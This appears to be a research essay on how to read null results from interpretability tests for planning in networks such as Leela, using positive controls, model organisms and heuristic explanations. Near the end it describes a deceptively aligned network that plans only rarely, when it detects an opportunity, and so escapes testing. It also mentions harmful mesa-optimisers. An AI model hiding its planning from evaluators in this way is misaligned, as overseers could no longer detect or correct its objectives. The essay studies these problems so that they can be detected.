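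The Leela result should also raise the prior probability of look-ahead in the other network, because both learned from the results of tree search. If we started at 80% instead of 50%, a null result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 would lower the probability to about 77%.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by training a whole-board decoder on Leela. They already have thousands of puzzles in which a probe can read the third move, and could count how often the decoder also shows that move. If it rarely did, the method can miss this kind of look-ahead, and the original negative result would be even weaker evidence against look-ahead.

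### Why a test may find nothing

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the network doesn't plan. This becomes much more convincing if researchers find another mechanism that accounts for the network's behaviour and show that the network loses the ability without it. The Go study did part of this when it traced most of the effect of a ladder breaker to one channel.

A network may also store its plan in a form that the test can't detect. *Spectral Journey* (2025) studies transformers that predict the shortest path through a graph using distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the graph's links. The paper describes a similar algorithm in another group's models. That algorithm uses distances between points instead, possibly because the input represents the graph differently. A test that checks for candidate paths written out step by step could miss both algorithms.

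One check is to try probes based on different assumptions. In the study of GPT-OSS-20B, a small neural network decoded far more of the map than a linear probe. Another check is to use methods that don't require a precise guess in advance. NicholasKees and janus recommend methods that measure many things at once when researchers don't yet know the right question. In the Sokoban research, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues found competing routes only when they inspected every channel by hand.

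A negative result may also come from testing the wrong layer or token. In Leela, for example, a test of the last layer alone would miss the importance of the third move's square, because by then the information has moved to the first move's square. Researchers should therefore test every layer and token they can, and record where the network's answer becomes fixed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an apparent difference between two language models that arose because the measurement was taken after one model's decision was already fixed.

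A test can also miss planning if its problems require little of it. Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a path-finding problem by its *lookahead*, the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right route from the others. Random graphs would mostly produce problems that need little search, so they generated equal numbers of problems for each lookahead. Researchers can't set the difficulty of chess positions so exactly, but they can filter the positions with a weaker network, as Jenner and colleagues did. A network may still look ahead in positions it gets wrong, since Sandmann and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in thousands of puzzles that Leela failed.

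Finally, the measurement may be too weak to detect anything at the chosen place. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether certain directions in a language model's activations lay within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", which represents moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, a direction had to score above 0.557 to stand out from random ones. Directions already known to represent moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47, so a low score for any other direction did not show that it lay outside the subspace.

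The activations at that token effectively varied in only about 15 dimensions. On average, a random direction in a space that small has about √(3/15) = 0.45 of its length in any three-dimensional subspace, so even unrelated directions score highly. Reblitz-Richardson could not have seen this problem from the score alone, and found it only by testing directions that should have passed.

More trials let an experiment detect smaller effects, as in Jacopin's large test for rhyme planning, but they don't help if the intervention wouldn't change a plan even if the network had one.

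Even after all these checks, Eftekharizadeh argues, a failed intervention shows only that an effect is "not established" for the method, place, output and strength tested. The network could use other components or encode the information in a nonlinear form. This rule is sensible for a single experiment of unknown sensitivity, but if a test reliably detects planning in similar networks, a null result is evidence against planning.

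### Testing the test on a known planner

To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need positive controls, which are networks already known to plan. They can run the test on many of these networks and count how often it detects planning.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a positive control in its tests of a simpler question, whether a feature in a language model helps to predict a particular word. For each feature, the control was to ablate the direction in the activations that most affects the model's score for that word. A sensitive test should detect the effect of this ablation.

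| Model and layer | Directions tested | Detected | Control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |

The control failed when ablating the direction damaged the prediction of the chosen word less than other predictions. This happened so often in the larger model that the researchers used only the results from the smaller one. The 7% doesn't measure the test's sensitivity, because there was usually no suitable effect to detect. The remaining rates may be too high, since the same score determined both whether a control was valid and whether the test detected it.

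For planning, the best controls may be networks that researchers train to search or predict the future. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) used continuations from Stockfish to train a chess network, DiffuSearch, to produce its next move together with the moves and boards that follow. DiffuSearch starts with a sequence of random or blank entries and fills it in over 20 steps, so later moves can influence the first one. With 10,000 training games, it chose Stockfish's preferred move in 41.3% of positions, compared with 22.1% for a network of the same design trained to predict only the next move.

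Researchers could test whether a probe or decoder finds the continuation that DiffuSearch is about to produce, but they would first have to show that the network uses that continuation to choose its move. Ye and colleagues replaced Stockfish's future moves in the training data with random ones, but kept the boards that the random moves would produce. The network still chose the right move 39.5% of the time. When the boards were random too, its accuracy fell to 22.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how moves change the board, and the network may not choose its first move because of the particular line it predicts. Editing the predicted line and checking whether the first move changes would help settle whether it does.

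The path-finding networks of Saparov and colleagues are a better control in this respect, because shortcuts are of little use on the training problems. The researchers traced which attention operations affected the answer and checked whether these operations merged sets of reachable points all the way along the route. Applied to 2,000 problems, this method identified the merging algorithm in almost all the examples from networks that had learned the task, but not in a network with random weights.

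That is encouraging, but a network with random weights is easy to exclude because it can't solve the problems. The false-positive rate matters most for networks that solve many problems using heuristics. An ideal experiment would compare planners and non-planners that perform equally well.

The Sokoban network could also be a useful control because it learned to plan without being instructed to, and researchers have traced its plans to the weights. No published study seems to have used this network, DiffuSearch or the path-finding networks to measure how often a general test for planning succeeds.

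A test may also work better on networks that researchers trained to show a behaviour than on those that acquire it in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They trained the models in several ways but made each quirk about equally strong. An activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time on average. For models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's output, the figure was 16.3%.

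If these rates were sensitivities to planning, the probability of planning after a null result would be 38% in the first case and 47% in the second, using the same prior and false-positive rate as before. A sensitivity measured on one kind of artificial planner may therefore be badly wrong for another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many different ways.

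*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such models should reliably show the intended behaviour, keep their general abilities, and have outputs and activations without obvious artificial signs. Several earlier studies it reviews reported only the first. For a chess planner, the other two would mean checking that the network still plays ordinary positions well and that its plan isn't unusually easy to find.

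### The case for heuristics

If sensitive tests kept finding no planning, the most natural explanation would be that networks are large collections of heuristics. Negative results from two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, would reduce a 50% prior probability of planning to about 1%. So far, however, the best evidence for this explanation comes from identifying the heuristics directly.

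In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they used activation patching to find the components that matter, then replaced every other component's activation with its average. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score given to the right answer. Good performance required only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer.

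Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain interval. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. No neuron has to calculate 158 exactly. Combining a rule for results between 150 and 180 with a rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could eliminate 168 and 178.

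To test this explanation, the researchers removed all the neurons associated with one heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several relevant heuristics reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant ones. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

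This is strong evidence that a network can combine many approximate rules to solve a task for which an exact algorithm exists. But Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule using patterns that people can recognise. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as one token, and models that process it digit by digit might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

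A combination of such rules can also arguably be an algorithm. For example, finding a sum's approximate size and its last digit, then combining the two, is a reasonable way to add. Jenner and p.b. had a similar disagreement about whether Leela's patterns could be general enough to count as look-ahead. Arithmetic also doesn't require choosing between future actions, so a network could use heuristics for arithmetic and still plan in chess.

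In chess, p.b.'s test on composed problems gives the heuristics view some support, because Leela often found the first move of a forced mate without predicting a win. The Sokoban network is good evidence that networks can do more than apply heuristics. A mixture is likely in many cases. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that even their path-finding networks may use heuristics on some problems, alongside the merging algorithm.

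### What a null leaves open

A good negative result rules out a particular form of planning in the situations tested. For example, if a probe found the third move in 90% of networks known to plan, but not in any layer of a chess network tested on 1,000 puzzles where look-ahead would help, this would be good evidence that the chess network doesn't represent the third move in that form on puzzles of that kind. The network might still plan using threats or groups of pieces, or in other types of position.

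Rare planning is especially easy to miss. If a network plans in one situation out of 1,000, even a perfect test on 500 randomly chosen situations has about a 61% chance of finding nothing. A deceptively aligned network might plan this rarely if it looked for ways to pursue its own objective only when it detected an opportunity. To rule this out, researchers would have to test situations that could trigger the planning, and they may not know what those are.

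A network may also spread its search over several forward passes. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then goes back to try another. Each network received the graph and a list of the points visited so far, and had to predict only the next point. Networks with three layers learned this on graphs of every size tested, although larger graphs were harder to learn. A test of the activations in one pass of such a network might find only the next step.

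The rest of the search is in the list. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* treats such a list as a form of chain of thought, in which the network keeps track of where it has been and when to turn back. Researchers testing a language model that reasons in writing would therefore have to examine its text as well as its activations, and change intermediate steps to see whether its later choices depend on them.

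A reliable negative result would make the danger from mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe less likely, at least in the situations tested, but it would not show that the network is safe. A mesa-controller, like the rocket in Demski's argument, could pursue a harmful target without comparing plans. A network could also cause harm through learned behaviour that serves no objective.
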